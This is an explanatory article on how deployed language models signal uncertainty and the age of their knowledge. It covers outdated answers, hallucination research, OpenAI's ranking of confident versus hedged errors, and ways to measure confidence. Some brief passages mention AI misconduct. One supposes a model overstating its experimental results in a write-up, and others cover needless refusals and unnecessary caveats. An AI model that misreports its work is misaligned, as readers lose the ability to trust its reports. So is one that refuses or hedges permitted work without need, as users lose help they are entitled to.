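# How deployed language models tell users about uncertainty and the age of their knowledge

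## What do users need to know about a language model's limits?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Developers build these models into assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people use to look up facts, draft and edit. An answer can be wrong, or it can be based on old information because the text a model learns from ends at some date. Users often cannot see either limit in the answer itself. Disclosure here means anything that tells them about these limits, such as the phrase "I'm not sure", a date beside a figure, a link to a source, a warning under the text box, or a page of documentation.

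*Can AI really find you the best savings deal?* (Jenkin, 2026), written for the British consumer organisation Which?, describes an exchange from 10 March 2026 that shows both limits. Jenkin asked the free version of ChatGPT where to put £25,000. It suggested a cash Isa, a tax-free savings account, partly because the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which repays customers when a bank fails, would protect up to £85,000. That had been the limit since 2017, but it rose to £120,000 on 1 December 2025. The Bank of England had announced the change two weeks earlier in *PRA confirms FSCS deposit limit to be increased to £120,000* (2025). Jenkin then asked directly how much protection his savings had, and ChatGPT again answered £85,000. Only when he asked for the source did it give the new limit, explain the change and link to the scheme's website.

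The figure was three months out of date, and the answer, as Jenkin reports it, did not mark it as doubtful. These two faults need different fixes. More recent information would have corrected the figure. Adding a date would not have corrected it but would have made it much safer to read, since "£85,000 as of mid-2025" prompts a saver to look for a newer figure. For a saver with £25,000, the mistake made no difference. Someone with £100,000 in one bank would have concluded that £15,000 of it was at risk, and if the limit had fallen instead of risen, the same kind of mistake could have led savers to leave money unprotected.

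It is unclear why ChatGPT gave the old limit. Jenkin blames its use of web pages that may be out of date. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, replied that its models are trained on data up to a certain point, and recommended the built-in search tool. Either outdated web pages or outdated training data could produce this answer.

### Where an answer comes from

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they fit it to a very large body of text so that it gets better at predicting the next word. In post-training, they adjust it to behave as a useful assistant. Anthropic describes its Claude Sonnet 5.5 model in these terms. Once training ends, using the model does not by itself update what it learned, so the model will not reflect a rule that changes the following month.

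The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contains nothing, or almost nothing. Developers usually publish a stated cutoff, though tests can show that a model's knowledge of some kinds of fact ends earlier. The documentation page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September 2026, so the model's knowledge was already at least two months old at release. Coverage is also uneven before the cutoff. Anthropic's short tutorial *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* warns users that knowledge is solid on common topics and thin on rare, recent or niche ones.

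When a language model doesn't know something, it can still give a plausible but false answer, which researchers call a hallucination. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The intended answer was the Production Guild of Great Britain.

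Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination partly by how often facts repeat in the training text. A model learns grammar and spelling well because their patterns turn up everywhere. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if one appears once or never, the model can learn that a date belongs in that place in the sentence without learning which date. Under simplified assumptions, the researchers prove that a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals rarely cause trouble because they appear so often. The result applies to the model before post-training, which reduces these errors, but the researchers argue that the usual scoring of models rewards guessing and so helps the errors persist.

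Outdated facts are harder in one respect, because the repetition that keeps a model from inventing a capital city also favours old figures. The £85,000 limit was correct for about eight years and must have appeared on a great many pages. *Before You Trust AI With Your Retirement, Take These 7 Fact-Checking Steps*, an October 2026 guide from Kiplinger, gives an American example. The age at which retirees must start withdrawing from certain accounts was 70½, then 72, then 73, and will rise to 75 in 2033. Web pages giving each of these ages are still online, and most carry no date.

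Operators, the companies that run products built on a model, can add information after training. They can write a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation to instruct the model. It can contain today's date, the stated cutoff, or an instruction to search when a question concerns something that changes. Operators can also use retrieval, which fetches documents, often by web search, for the model to use in its answer. With retrieval, the date of the fetched page may matter instead of the cutoff. In both cases, the useful measure is data age, the time between the date of the information behind an answer and when the user reads it.

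Web search makes outdated answers less common but does not eliminate them. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models with web search switched on for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*. In June 2026, they asked each model 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten US states. Of the English answers, 6% were outdated, another 6% were inaccurate in other ways, and 16% were incomplete or unclear. Five of the six models gave an old deadline for Arizona voters whose ballot signature officials could not verify. Their answers gave five business days after the election, but the 2026 rule is five calendar days, so a voter who relied on them could miss the deadline. Only a third of the answers that cited no source were complete, and the researchers think the model had probably not searched in those cases. They chose the states partly because election rules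 there had recently changed or were under dispute, so the 6% figure for outdated answers is likely higher than it would be nationally.

Researchers disagree about whether developers could ever eliminate false answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be correct on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to training goals and incentives rather than an inherent defect. A model can always avoid a false statement by declining to answer, but declining is a form of disclosure, so users need some signal under either position.

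### Three reasons for being wrong

The right signal depends on what went wrong. Sometimes the model never learned the fact. In an earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. In such cases, the model should abstain (decline to answer because it does not know) or hedge (mark its answer as uncertain). A model with partial knowledge can also give a vaguer answer, such as "sometime in autumn". Since somebody does know the fact, it helps to add where the user might find it.

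In other cases, a fact changed after the model learned it. "I don't know" is then a poor response, because the model has a definite answer that was once right, and its confidence may be well founded because the training text supported that answer. It is better for the model to give the date of its information and refer the user to whoever sets the current rule. The model can do this without having the new figure. It only has to recognise that deposit limits, tax thresholds and voting deadlines can change, which is much easier.

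The third case is a question with no settled answer. The evidence may be disputed, the answer may depend on the user's values, or nobody may know. A plain "I'm not sure" can mislead here, since it suggests that a better-informed source would be sure. Saying that the question is open, and why, is more accurate. Similarly, when a question leaves out a necessary detail, the model can ask for it or explain what the answer depends on. When Jenkin asked for the best savings rate, ChatGPT properly replied that the rate depends on the type of account.

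Researchers sort these cases more finely. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline to answer when they should, has six categories: questions that have no agreed answer, rest on a false premise, concern events after pretraining, are subjective, lack context, or have no clear intent. The list omits settled facts that a particular model happened not to learn. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), which used 8,220 prompts from the benchmark, 3,678 of them unanswerable, notes that the benchmark's scoring divides problems into only two classes, answerable and unanswerable. A model could therefore score well while leaving users unable to tell a fact that has changed from one that nobody knows.

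Some mistakes fit none of the three. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked in ten separate trials how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three each time. A date or a search would not have helped it count the letters.

The share of errors that come from outdated information varies by subject. In the voting test, outdated answers made up about a fifth of defective answers. The share was far smaller in a test by Saturn, a firm that sells AI to financial advisers, which put 121 money questions to 18 models, five times each. Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that the 17 current models failed 57% of the time under a strict standard that required every relevant figure, warning and deadline. Outdated guidance accounted for 2.3% of the failures and invented rules for 6.1%, while many more were answers that left something out. Saturn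 also found that the models gave wrong answers in the same authoritative tone as right ones, so readers had no clear signal of which to doubt.

### Confidence that matches the record

A signal of doubt is useful only if it tracks how often the model is right. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Of 100 answers that a model gives at 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* gives the example of weather forecasting, where it should rain on 30% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

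Calibration is measured over many answers, so one wrong answer at 80% confidence doesn't show that a model is poorly calibrated. Even a well-calibrated model's confidence can be uninformative. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right and attaches "80%" to every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose another model gives 50 answers at 98% confidence, with 49 right, and the other 50 at 62%, with 31 right. It is equally well calibrated, and the user can see that the second group needs more checking.

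A model's calibration also gets worse over time. If a model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and gets 80 right, it is well calibrated on those questions. But if the rules behind ten of those correct answers change during the following year, the same model giving the same answers with the same confidence will be right only 70 times.

### Trust and reliance

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, take the distinction between trust and reliance from research on how people work with machines. Trust is a user's attitude towards a system, which researchers measure by asking users about it. Reliance is what the user does with an answer, which researchers measure by whether the user accepts it. A person may distrust chatbots in general but still rely on an answer because checking it takes too long. Overreliance means accepting wrong answers.

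Disclosure should give users a reason to accept a model's good answers and check its bad ones. If a model is right 80 times in 100, a user who accepts everything gets 80 good answers and 20 bad ones, and a user who rejects everything avoids the 20 bad ones but loses the 80 good ones. Raising trust in all the answers equally pushes users towards accepting everything. Helping them accept the 80 and check the 20 may mean lowering their trust in some answers.

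Signs of reliability can even mislead users about a model's limits. Biswas and Lin cite an experiment in which citations raised trust although the support behind them was weak. Their own study of 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of chatbot conversations looked at those in which a user replied to a claim that could be checked. Of the answers, 31.9% invoked research, experts or some other authority, and 1.33% included a written-out web address. A phrase like "according to the official notice" sounds like evidence but gives the reader no source to open. The conversations date from 2025 or earlier, so current products with search may do better.

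### Where disclosure can happen

A developer or operator can put a warning in four places. The table applies each of them to the savings question.

| Layer | Who controls it | What it could have done for the saver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's wording | The developer, through training; the model produces it afresh for each answer | Given the limit as a 2025 figure and suggested checking it |
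| The interface around the answer | The product's designers | Shown a link to the compensation scheme, a date, or a fixed line saying that the assistant can make mistakes |
| The system prompt | The operator | Given the model today's date and told it to search for financial limits |
| Published documentation | The developer | Stated the cutoff and explained what it means |

Some layers can distinguish a good answer from a bad one, including wording and any link or date attached to a particular answer. A standing notice is a fixed warning shown with every answer, so it cannot make that distinction and would have looked the same beside £85,000 and £120,000. Users normally see the system prompt only through its effect on the model's answers, and it belongs to a product, not to the model itself. De la Fuente and colleagues accessed five of their six models through developers' interfaces, which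 they caution do not necessarily carry the system prompts of the consumer apps.

Documentation can be precise, but users have to look for it. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, a help page separate from the chat, explains the knowledge cutoff and warns that "Confidence isn't reliability". Precise dates can also need interpretation. Anthropic's developer documentation gives Claude Haiku 4.5 a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of February 2025, meaning the end of the period for which the model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable. Anthropic's help page for ordinary users, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, gives July 2025 for the same model, because that page reports when the training data ends. A user who finds only the help page could reasonably expect five more months of dependable knowledge than the developer documentation supports.

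## Why is a confident error treated as worse than a hedged error or no answer?

A language model that might be wrong can answer confidently, answer with a hedge, or abstain. Since either kind of answer can be right or wrong, there are five possible outcomes. Before developers can train a model to choose well, they have to decide how good or bad each outcome is. OpenAI has published its ranking, in which a confident error is the worst outcome.

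### OpenAI's ranking

OpenAI (2024) gave the order in the first version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. From best to worst, it runs:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

OpenAI also suggested that a model should write something like "I don't know" when it has no leading guess, and "I think" or "It might be" when its guess could easily be wrong. Its confidence and hedging should also take account of the stakes when a wrong answer could do major harm.

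OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) has the same five steps in the same order, but adds that the ranking is no reason to avoid expressing uncertainty. A hedged right answer ranks below a confident one, but the model chooses its wording before anyone has checked the answer, and a hedge may be the best choice at that point. OpenAI wants the model to become more certain by reasoning and using tools, and to express any remaining doubt whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does.

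OpenAI also grades sample answers in the 2025 version. In one pair of examples, a user asks for the MD5 hash of a word, a string of 32 characters that a program computes from the text. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so the model can recall it. OpenAI accepts the right hash stated plainly and treats adding "If I remember correctly" as a minor fault. The model has not memorised the hash of "gremlin", so OpenAI approves a reply that says it isn't sure and names a tool that can compute the hash. OpenAI labels a wrong hash after "I believe" as a violation, and the same wrong hash without the qualifier as a worse one.

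The grades are different for a hard competition maths problem. It is a minor fault if the model tries, fails and admits it, or if it gives a flawed solution but identifies the doubtful assumption behind it. A confident wrong solution is a violation, and so is "This question is too hard for me" with no attempt. The value of abstaining therefore depends on what the model tried first and what it offers instead. The value of a hedged error also varies, because a flawed proof with its weak step marked can still help someone, while a wrong hash is useless however the model words it.

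OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since then. The update of 18 August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, which do not mention the ranking. A further version, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, followed on 29 October 2026. It removed much of the detailed style guidance and grouped the guidance under five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the new text with the old and found the two similar in philosophy and in practice.

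The ranking therefore stood from May 2024 until at least October 2025. The principle behind the five-step line is still in the current Spec, but it is unclear whether the line itself is. The Spec also describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its production models did not yet fully reflect it.

### When an answer is worth the risk

The ranking gives an order but no amounts, and a model needs amounts to decide whether to answer. The simplest case has two choices, answering and abstaining. Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores minus *k*. Then *k* is the number of right answers needed to make up for one wrong one. If the chance of being right is *p*, the average score from answering is

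*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

Abstaining always scores 0, so answering pays only when this expression is above 0. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(1 + *k*) > *k*, or

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

With *k* = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With *k* = 3 the threshold is 75%, and with *k* = 9 it is 90%.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right on a test that gives one point for a right answer, deducts *k* points for a wrong one, and gives zero for abstaining. If *k* is 3, the model scores 80 − 60 = 20, which is better than abstaining on every question. If *k* is 9, the same accuracy scores 80 − 180 = −100, and the model would do better to abstain every time. If *k* is 0, even an unlikely guess can raise the score and cannot lower it, so a test that gives no marks for either a blank or a wrong answer rewards guessing.

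The right value of *k* depends on the user as well as the question. The outdated deposit limit that ChatGPT gave Jenkin would be harmless to a saver with £25,000 but not to one with £100,000. Both savers could ask the same question and get the same answer, and the model may not know how much either has saved.

### Adding the hedge

With a hedge as a third choice, the model needs a value for each of the five outcomes. The following values are illustrative and keep OpenAI's order: 1 for a confident right answer, 0.7 for a hedged right answer, 0 for no answer, −0.5 for a hedged wrong answer and −3 for a confident wrong answer. The average scores are then:

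- plain answer: *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3
- hedged answer: 0.7*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) = 1.2*p* − 0.5
- abstention: 0

Hedging beats abstaining when 1.2*p* > 0.5, so *p* must be above about 0.42. A plain answer beats a hedged one when 4*p* − 3 > 1.2*p* − 0.5, so *p* must be above about 0.89. The model should therefore abstain when *p* is below about 0.42, hedge when it is between 0.42 and 0.89, and answer plainly when it is higher.

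On 100 questions that the model has an 80% chance each of getting right, plain answers score a total of 20 and hedged answers score 46. At 95%, plain answers score 80 and hedged answers 64. At 30%, plain answers score −180 and hedged answers −14, so giving no answer is best.

If the model could not hedge, it should answer plainly whenever it is at least 75% sure, since the penalty for a confident error is 3. Being able to hedge raises that threshold to 89%, because a hedged error is penalized less. It also lets the model offer answers it is between 42% and 75% sure of, which it would otherwise have to withhold.

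These thresholds come from the illustrative values, not from the ranking. Each row below ranks the outcomes in the same order and lists their values from the confident right answer to the confident wrong one.

| Values of the five outcomes | Abstain | Hedge | Answer plainly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0.7, 0, −0.5, −3 | below 42% | 42% to 89% | above 89% |
| 1, 0.9, 0, −0.1, −0.2 | below 10% | 10% to 50% | above 50% |
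| 1, 0.9, 0, −2, −30 | below 69% | 69% to 99.6% | above 99.6% |
| 1, 0.2, 0, −1, −1.5 | below 60% | never | above 60% |

The second row might suit a pub quiz, and the third might suit a question about a drug dose. In the last row, a hedge removes most of the value of a right answer and only slightly reduces the penalty for a wrong one, so the model should never hedge. Two developers could both adopt OpenAI's ranking and still build assistants that behave very differently.

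The ranking alone shows that a model should answer plainly when it is certain to be right and abstain when it is certain to be wrong. Between those extremes, the best choice depends on the gaps between the values. Two gaps determine when to switch from a hedged to a plain answer. The first is how much worse an error is without a hedge (2.5 points in the first row), and the second is how much a hedge lowers the value of a right answer (0.3 points). The threshold is the first gap divided by the sum of both, 2.5/2.8, or about 89%.

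The calculation also assumes that the model's confidence is calibrated. If a model estimates a 90% chance of being right but the true chance is 70%, it will answer plainly under the first row and score −0.2 on average, whereas a hedge would have scored 0.34.

### Errors that nobody checks

A wrong figure is equally wrong with or without "I think" in front of it, so the case for scoring a confident error at −3 and a hedged one at −0.5 has to rest on what the reader does next. The expected harm from an answer is roughly

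chance of an error × chance that nobody checks it × cost of the error

An answer that shows no doubt gives users no particular reason to check it, so they are more likely to miss an error. A model can therefore become more accurate and still do more harm. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time and users miss 90% of those errors. They then miss nine errors in every 100 answers. With a less accurate model that is wrong 20% of the time, but whose errors users miss only 40% of the time, they miss eight. If each missed error does the same harm, the more accurate model does slightly more harm overall.

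Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raises the same concern about AI tools that may hallucinate less but present their remaining errors in polished, very confident language. It warns that people might stop checking if the tools are right often enough. That could be sensible for the user, because each check finds fewer errors, but it means that the harm a model does depends on more than its accuracy.

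The second factor in the formula is the chance that a *wrong* answer goes unchecked, which depends on which answers the model hedges. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong. If the model hedges none of them and users check 10%, 90 errors get through. If it hedges 200 answers, including 60 of the wrong ones, users might check 80% of the hedged answers and 10% of the rest. They would then miss 12 of the 60 hedged errors and 36 of the 40 others, or 48 in all. This takes 240 checks, which would miss 76 errors if spread at random. Most of the gain therefore comes from checking the answers more likely to be wrong, rather than from checking more answers. A model that hedges everything loses that benefit because its hedges no longer help users choose which answers to check.

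Another objection to confident errors, which does not depend on harm, is that they give a false impression of both the fact and how good the model's grounds are. A hedged error gives a false impression only of the fact. OpenAI's 2025 Spec similarly calls for the model to be forthright about its confidence as well as its knowledge. On this view, stating a lucky guess as fact is also a fault, although the ranking would place it at the top.

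### Do users take over a system's confidence?

The argument about harm assumes that people treat a confident answer as a reason to be confident themselves. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested something close to this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so the advice was almost always wrong.

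In the first two experiments, participants declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions without the model, and 6% and 3% with it. In the three later experiments, among participants with no money at stake, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% without the model to 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale of 100. Participants with the model answered more questions but got fewer right, so its advice must have led some of them to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right.

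In half of the groups in the later experiments, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and declining cost nothing. This is the *k* = 1 case, where answering makes sense only above a 50% chance of being right. In the confidence experiment, participants under these rules who had the model reported an average confidence of 73.5 but got only 17% of the questions right. They declined 2% and got about 81% wrong, losing an average of roughly 6.4 cents a question. Participants without the model lost about 1.3 cents a question, and declining every question would have avoided any loss.

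The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reported that the incentives barely helped. That is a fair description of how often participants declined to answer, which stayed at 8% or less whenever the model was available, but it is less fair for accuracy. With the model available, the incentives raised the share of right answers from 10% to 17%, 11% to 16% and 7% to 14% in the three experiments. Participants with incentives asked for the advice less often when they had to request it. In the last experiment the advice appeared automatically, so they must have overridden it more often.

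These results do not show how much chatbots lower accuracy in ordinary use. Following a model's advice is often sensible when the model is usually right, and Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether such a model would cause the same drop in how often people decline to answer. Several stronger models often answered the same film questions correctly, though all of them failed on the hardest. The experiments show that access to a wrong answer can make people more confident, but because no group received hedged advice, they do not show whether "I'm not sure, but" would have prevented this.

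*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) varied the confidence that an AI system expressed. Participants were more likely to accept its recommendations when it expressed high confidence, even when the recommendations were wrong. When it expressed less confidence than its accuracy warranted, they rejected good advice. These results support treating a confident error as the worst outcome, but they also show that needless hedging can do harm.

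In another set of experiments, Shaw and Nave (2026) secretly varied whether the AI was right. As Marcoccia and colleagues describe the results, people who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and neither incentives nor time pressure removed the effect. UC Irvine (2025) also reports that people generally overestimate how accurate language models are.

An overconfident answer is likely to do more harm when it is hard to check. A reader can look up a deposit limit in a minute. But if a model runs a series of experiments and overstates the results in its write-up, testing its claims properly may mean repeating some of the experiments, and many readers would have little besides the write-up to go on.

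### Where the ranking gives less guidance

Some confident errors do almost no harm. If a model suggests code that fails as soon as the programmer runs it, the programmer will find the mistake whether or not the model hedged, so a confident error is hardly worse than a hedged one. Hedging each line would only slow the programmer down. This does not apply to code that runs but gives wrong results, because that error is as hard to catch as a wrong date in a paragraph. An error in a pub quiz may also do no harm, even if nobody ever notices it.

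OpenAI treats excess caution as a fault too. In one example in the 2025 Spec, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. OpenAI marks down both an answer that invents a definite motive and one that says only that it is all speculation. The approved answer gives the reported reasons and adds that neither company has confirmed them. OpenAI's release notes for the March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant listed both fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing" as improvements.

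Hedges also stop being useful if people don't read them. In the first set of values above, a hedged error scores −0.5 and a confident one −3, on the assumption that the hedge makes users more careful. If everyone skips the hedge, a hedged answer has the same effect as a plain one and should meet the same 75% threshold. A developer who still relies on the hedge will let the model answer when it has at least a 42% chance of being right. If that chance is 50%, the developer expects 100 hedged answers to score 10 in total, but they actually score −100.

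In practice, only some users will notice the hedge. At a 60% chance of being right, a hedged answer scores 0.22 with a user who takes the hedge into account and −0.6 with one who ignores it. It beats silence only if more than about 73% of users take it into account. The value of a hedge therefore depends partly on users, and a developer has to measure it instead of assuming it. Hedges on every answer are likely to do badly on this measure, since users can't tell from them which answers to check.

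Finally, the calculations so far have given abstention a score of 0, but abstaining often hurts the user, who may miss a deadline or go to a source less reliable than the model. If abstaining instead scores −*a*, answering has a higher expected score when *p* is above (*k* − *a*)/(*k* + 1). With *k* = 3, a penalty of 1 for abstaining lowers the threshold from 75% to 50%. With *k* = 9, the same penalty lowers it from 90% to 80%.

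A large enough penalty for abstaining changes the ranking. With the first set of values, giving no answer becomes worse than giving a hedged wrong answer once that penalty exceeds 0.5. Suppose someone describes sudden weakness on one side of the body and asks what it could be. "This may be a stroke, call an ambulance now" might be wrong and lead to an unnecessary call, but declining to answer could delay treatment for a real stroke. Here, the third and fourth places in OpenAI's order should be swapped. A confident wrong answer that nothing is the matter would still come last.

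## Can a model tell when it is likely to be wrong, and does it say so?

Every threshold for answering, hedging or abstaining depends on the chance that an answer is right. Developers can't measure that chance directly, so they estimate it from confidence signals. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) groups the methods into three families. Some use the probabilities that the model calculates as it writes, some ask the model to state its confidence, and some compare several answers to the same question.

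### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one, usually one of the most likely. After "The capital of France is", the model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.97. For the birthday of a little-known person, it might spread the probability over dozens of dates.

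Most answers contain several tokens, so a product has to combine their probabilities. Multiplying them penalises length, since ten tokens at 0.95 each come to only 0.60. The usual solution is to average the logarithms of the probabilities and convert the average back. Villavicencio and colleagues did this for each word in answers from gpt-4o-mini, an OpenAI model:

uncertainty = 1 − exp[(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*]

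Suppose the model splits the word "uncertainty" into "un", "certain" and "ty", and gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.105, −0.511 and −0.223, which average −0.280. Raising e to that average gives 0.76, so the word's uncertainty is 1 − 0.76 = 0.24.

The same formula works for a whole answer, but the average can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. In a ten-token sentence about when a bridge opened, nine tokens might have a probability of 0.99 while the token that determines the year has 0.30, and the formula would give an average of 0.88. A developer who wants to know whether the year is right should score that token on its own.

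Token probabilities take almost no extra computation to obtain, because the model calculates them anyway. But they measure how likely the wording is, which is only loosely related to whether the claim is true. A model may divide its probability between "1932" and "in 1932", although the two mean the same. It may also give a popular misconception a high probability because the training text repeats it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, typically commit to an answer during the working, which inflates the probability of the final answer's tokens.

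A product can use this signal only if the model's provider returns the probabilities through its API. Villavicencio and colleagues could get them for gpt-4o-mini. If a provider doesn't return them, the product has to rely on the model's stated confidence or on repeated sampling, which need only the text of the answers.

### Stated confidence

Verbalised confidence is the simplest signal to collect. The operator adds an instruction such as "give your answer, then your confidence from 0 to 100%", and the model writes a few more tokens. This works through any interface, and users can read the result directly.

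A model produces a stated confidence such as "90%" in the same way as it produces the rest of its text. Unless training has tied these numbers to results, nothing makes them match the share of answers that are right. The typical failure is overconfidence, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that it often persists when the answer is wrong. They cite research in which asking the model to reason first made its stated confidence more faithful, so they had gpt-4o-mini write out its reasoning.

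### Agreement among repeated answers

A language model's software chooses tokens partly at random, so the model can answer the same question differently each time. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* interprets such disagreement as a sign that the model has no stable answer. When a model has learned a fact well, most of its answers should agree.

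Semantic entropy turns this into a number. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to detect invented answers. The system first asks the same question several times. It then groups the answers by meaning, using a model that judges whether one statement implies another. "It opened in 1932" and "The opening year was 1932" imply each other, so they belong together. Finally, the system calculates how widely the answers spread over the groups. In a simple version that counts answers, *p*ᵢ is the share in group *i* and the entropy is

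*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

If ten answers all give the same year, the entropy is 0. If nine agree and one differs, it is 0.33. If they split four, three, two and one across four years, it is 1.28. Ten different years would give the maximum of 2.30. Without the grouping, ten differently worded sentences that all gave 1932 would also score 2.30.

According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, semantic entropy detected errors more reliably than token-level confidence, in both short answers and longer texts. Systems that answered only when semantic entropy was low became more accurate overall. The method needs no retraining, but it does need more computing. Generating ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computing as generating one, and comparing every pair takes up to 45 further judgements. That may be acceptable for a hospital's question-answering tool but expensive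 for a free chatbot.

The method detects only wrong answers that are also arbitrary, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. A model that has learned something false will repeat it. ChatGPT gave Jenkin the old £85,000 deposit limit twice in one conversation, and if it had given the same figure ten times, the entropy would have been 0. Token probabilities and stated confidence are likely to miss this error too, because the training text supported the old figure so strongly. Recognising that its information is old is a separate problem for a model from recognising a guess.

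### Two ways for a signal to be good

Researchers usually report calibration as the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 55 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10 + 0.025 = 0.125, meaning the model's confidence differs from its accuracy by an average of 12.5 percentage points. ECE ignores the direction of the gaps, so an equally underconfident model would score the same.

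Discrimination is how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model in the example has 125 right answers and 75 wrong ones, which make 9,375 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 3,150 pairs and the two tie in 4,575, so the AUROC is (3,150 + 2,287.5) ÷ 9,375, or 0.58.

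Good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination. The model in the first section that was right 80% of the time and gave every answer 80% confidence has an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of only 0.5, so a product could not use its confidence to choose which answers to flag. The model that gave 50 answers at 98% confidence and 50 at 62% also has an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.78. Flagging the 62% answers would catch 19 of its 20 errors, but a user who checked all 50 flagged answers would find that 31 were right.

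Damani and colleagues compared several signals of whether a model's answer is right, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the text often lacked the answer. They also tested it on six other question sets covering general knowledge, science and maths. The signals included a probe, which is a simple formula fitted to the numbers inside the model, and the output of a second language model trained to predict whether the first was right.

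| Signal | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other tests | AUROC, other tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence before training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Stated confidence after ordinary training | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Second model | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
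| Stated confidence after calibration training | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the probe was much better calibrated than the token probabilities but much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The token probabilities were therefore the better choice for flagging the answers most likely to be wrong, despite their ECE of 0.36. Developers can often correct poor calibration afterwards by checking a sample of answers and relabelling the scores. If answers scored 0.95 are right 60% of the time, the product can display 60%. Relabelling keeps the answers in the same order, so it cannot make the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

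The probe and the second model are also harder to obtain. A probe needs access to the model's internal state, which is available to the developer or anyone running an open model, but not through a text interface. Running the second model roughly doubles the computing required. Both did worse on questions unlike those in their training, so product developers would need to test them on the questions their own users ask.

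### Why models sound surer than their signals

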